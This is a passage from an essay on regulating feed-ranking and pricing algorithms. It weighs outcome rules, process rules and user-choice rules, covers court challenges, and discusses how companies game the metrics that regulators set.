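Outsiders also can't easily tell what a ranking is optimised for. A regulator could require the company to publish its formula, but if the formula rewards "predicted satisfaction", what that term measures depends on the data used to train the prediction. If the company trained it on viewing time, it would still be optimising for viewing time.

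Rules about outcomes avoid this problem, and they cover harm that nobody planned. The difficulty is deciding what would have happened otherwise. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, discuss a simple ranking formula:

score = value to the user − α × price

With α = 0 the site ignores price, and with α = 1 it ranks by value to the user minus price. Suppose one hotel is worth £150 to a traveller and costs £120, while another is worth £140 and costs £100. With α = 0 the first hotel ranks higher and the traveller gains £30. With α = 1 the second ranks higher and she gains £40, so the change seems to be worth £10.

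But hotels adapt to the formula. The second hotel could raise its price to £109 and still come first, leaving the traveller only £1 better off than before. Or the first hotel could cut its price to £109 to win back the top place, and she would be £11 better off. Franck and Peitz warn that researchers who ignore such reactions can get even the direction of the effect wrong. The same applies to feeds, since creators change what they make when the ranking changes.

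Companies can also respond to an outcome rule by staying just within its limit. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 observation that people engage more with a post the closer it comes to breaking Facebook's rules, wherever Facebook draws the line. A law that fined platforms for posts above some level of harm would leave a lot of profitable posts just below that level.

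Most of the *Better Feeds* proposals concern process. Platforms would publish the data and weights that their recommenders use, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge the teams that design the feed. These metrics may be the most revealing, because if a company says it wants satisfied users but promotes engineers for raising viewing time, outsiders can guess that the feed will favour viewing time.

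Moehring and colleagues also want every platform to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and let an independent auditor check them. This would catch slow effects like the one Facebook found with its extra notifications. Like shorter experiments, it would miss harm that also reaches the comparison group.

Financial regulators already rely on process rules. The SEC could punish Knight Capital for inadequate controls without showing that anyone intended its $460 million loss. The weakness of such rules is that companies can prepare for inspections. Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Even without cheating, a platform that knows which figures an auditor will check could improve those figures and neglect others.

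Rules that let users choose their feed require the least judgment from regulators, who don't have to decide what a good feed is. But the company still controls the options and how they are presented. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make it easier for Dutch users to choose a feed without profiling, and to keep that choice in place. Until then the apps had gone back to the profiled feed when people reopened them. *Better Feeds* proposes requiring at least one option to serve users' long-term interests, and making that option the default for children. This seems better than offering only a chronological feed, but somebody would have to define long-term interests.

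These approaches are most useful together. Mandatory long experiments can show which outcomes deserve a rule, and access to data can show whether people who switch feeds are happier. Fines based on outcomes make most sense for harms that are easy to count and attribute, such as warehouse injuries. For polarisation or lost sleep, process rules seem the better start, because they produce the evidence a stricter law would need.

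### The case for leaving the systems alone

The evidence of harm from ranking is thin. Most experiments that changed feeds found small effects or none, and hiding toxic posts may even have made people feel worse. A law based on a plausible theory could also do damage, especially if it applied to everybody at once and left no comparison group. This is a good argument against banning personalised feeds but a poor one against making platforms run and publish experiments, since the platforms hold most of the missing evidence.

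Free speech is a stronger obstacle in the United States. According to Moehring and colleagues, legislators in 35 states introduced more than 75 bills about social media algorithms in 2023 and 2024. More than a dozen became law, and many of those soon faced challenges in court. In 2024 the Supreme Court said that choosing and ordering posts can be a form of expression, much like editing a newspaper. Even a duty to disclose can fail, as it did the same year when an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they moderate certain kinds of content. Pricing laws face similar arguments. Devlin, in *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, warned in October 2026 that a ruling from the federal court in Manhattan could cause trouble for laws about personalised prices.

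The Supreme Court left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that says its software merely gives people what they click on sounds less responsible for the result, but also less like an editor expressing a view.

Regulation can also remove benefits. Franck and Peitz point out that an unsorted list of everything available is not a useful benchmark, because selecting and ordering are part of what people want from a platform. A traveller choosing among 4,000 hotels needs a ranking. Calder-Wang and Kim's results suggest that rent software may fill empty apartments faster in a slump, and a complete ban would end that benefit along with the higher prices. The RealPage settlement is meant to avoid this by restricting the data while leaving the software in use.

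Every rule needs something to measure, and companies will optimise for that measure. Suppose a law requires feeds to maximise long-term value, and regulators measure it by how many users are still active after a year. That would count compulsive users as well as satisfied ones. If regulators use surveys instead, a platform might learn to ask people just after a funny video. Campbell's law applies to regulators as much as to schools, so regulators would need to use several measures, keep some secret until after the test, and replace them when companies learn to game them. They would also need the power to change a target without waiting years for a new law, but courts may be reluctant to let them punish a company for missing a target that keeps changing.
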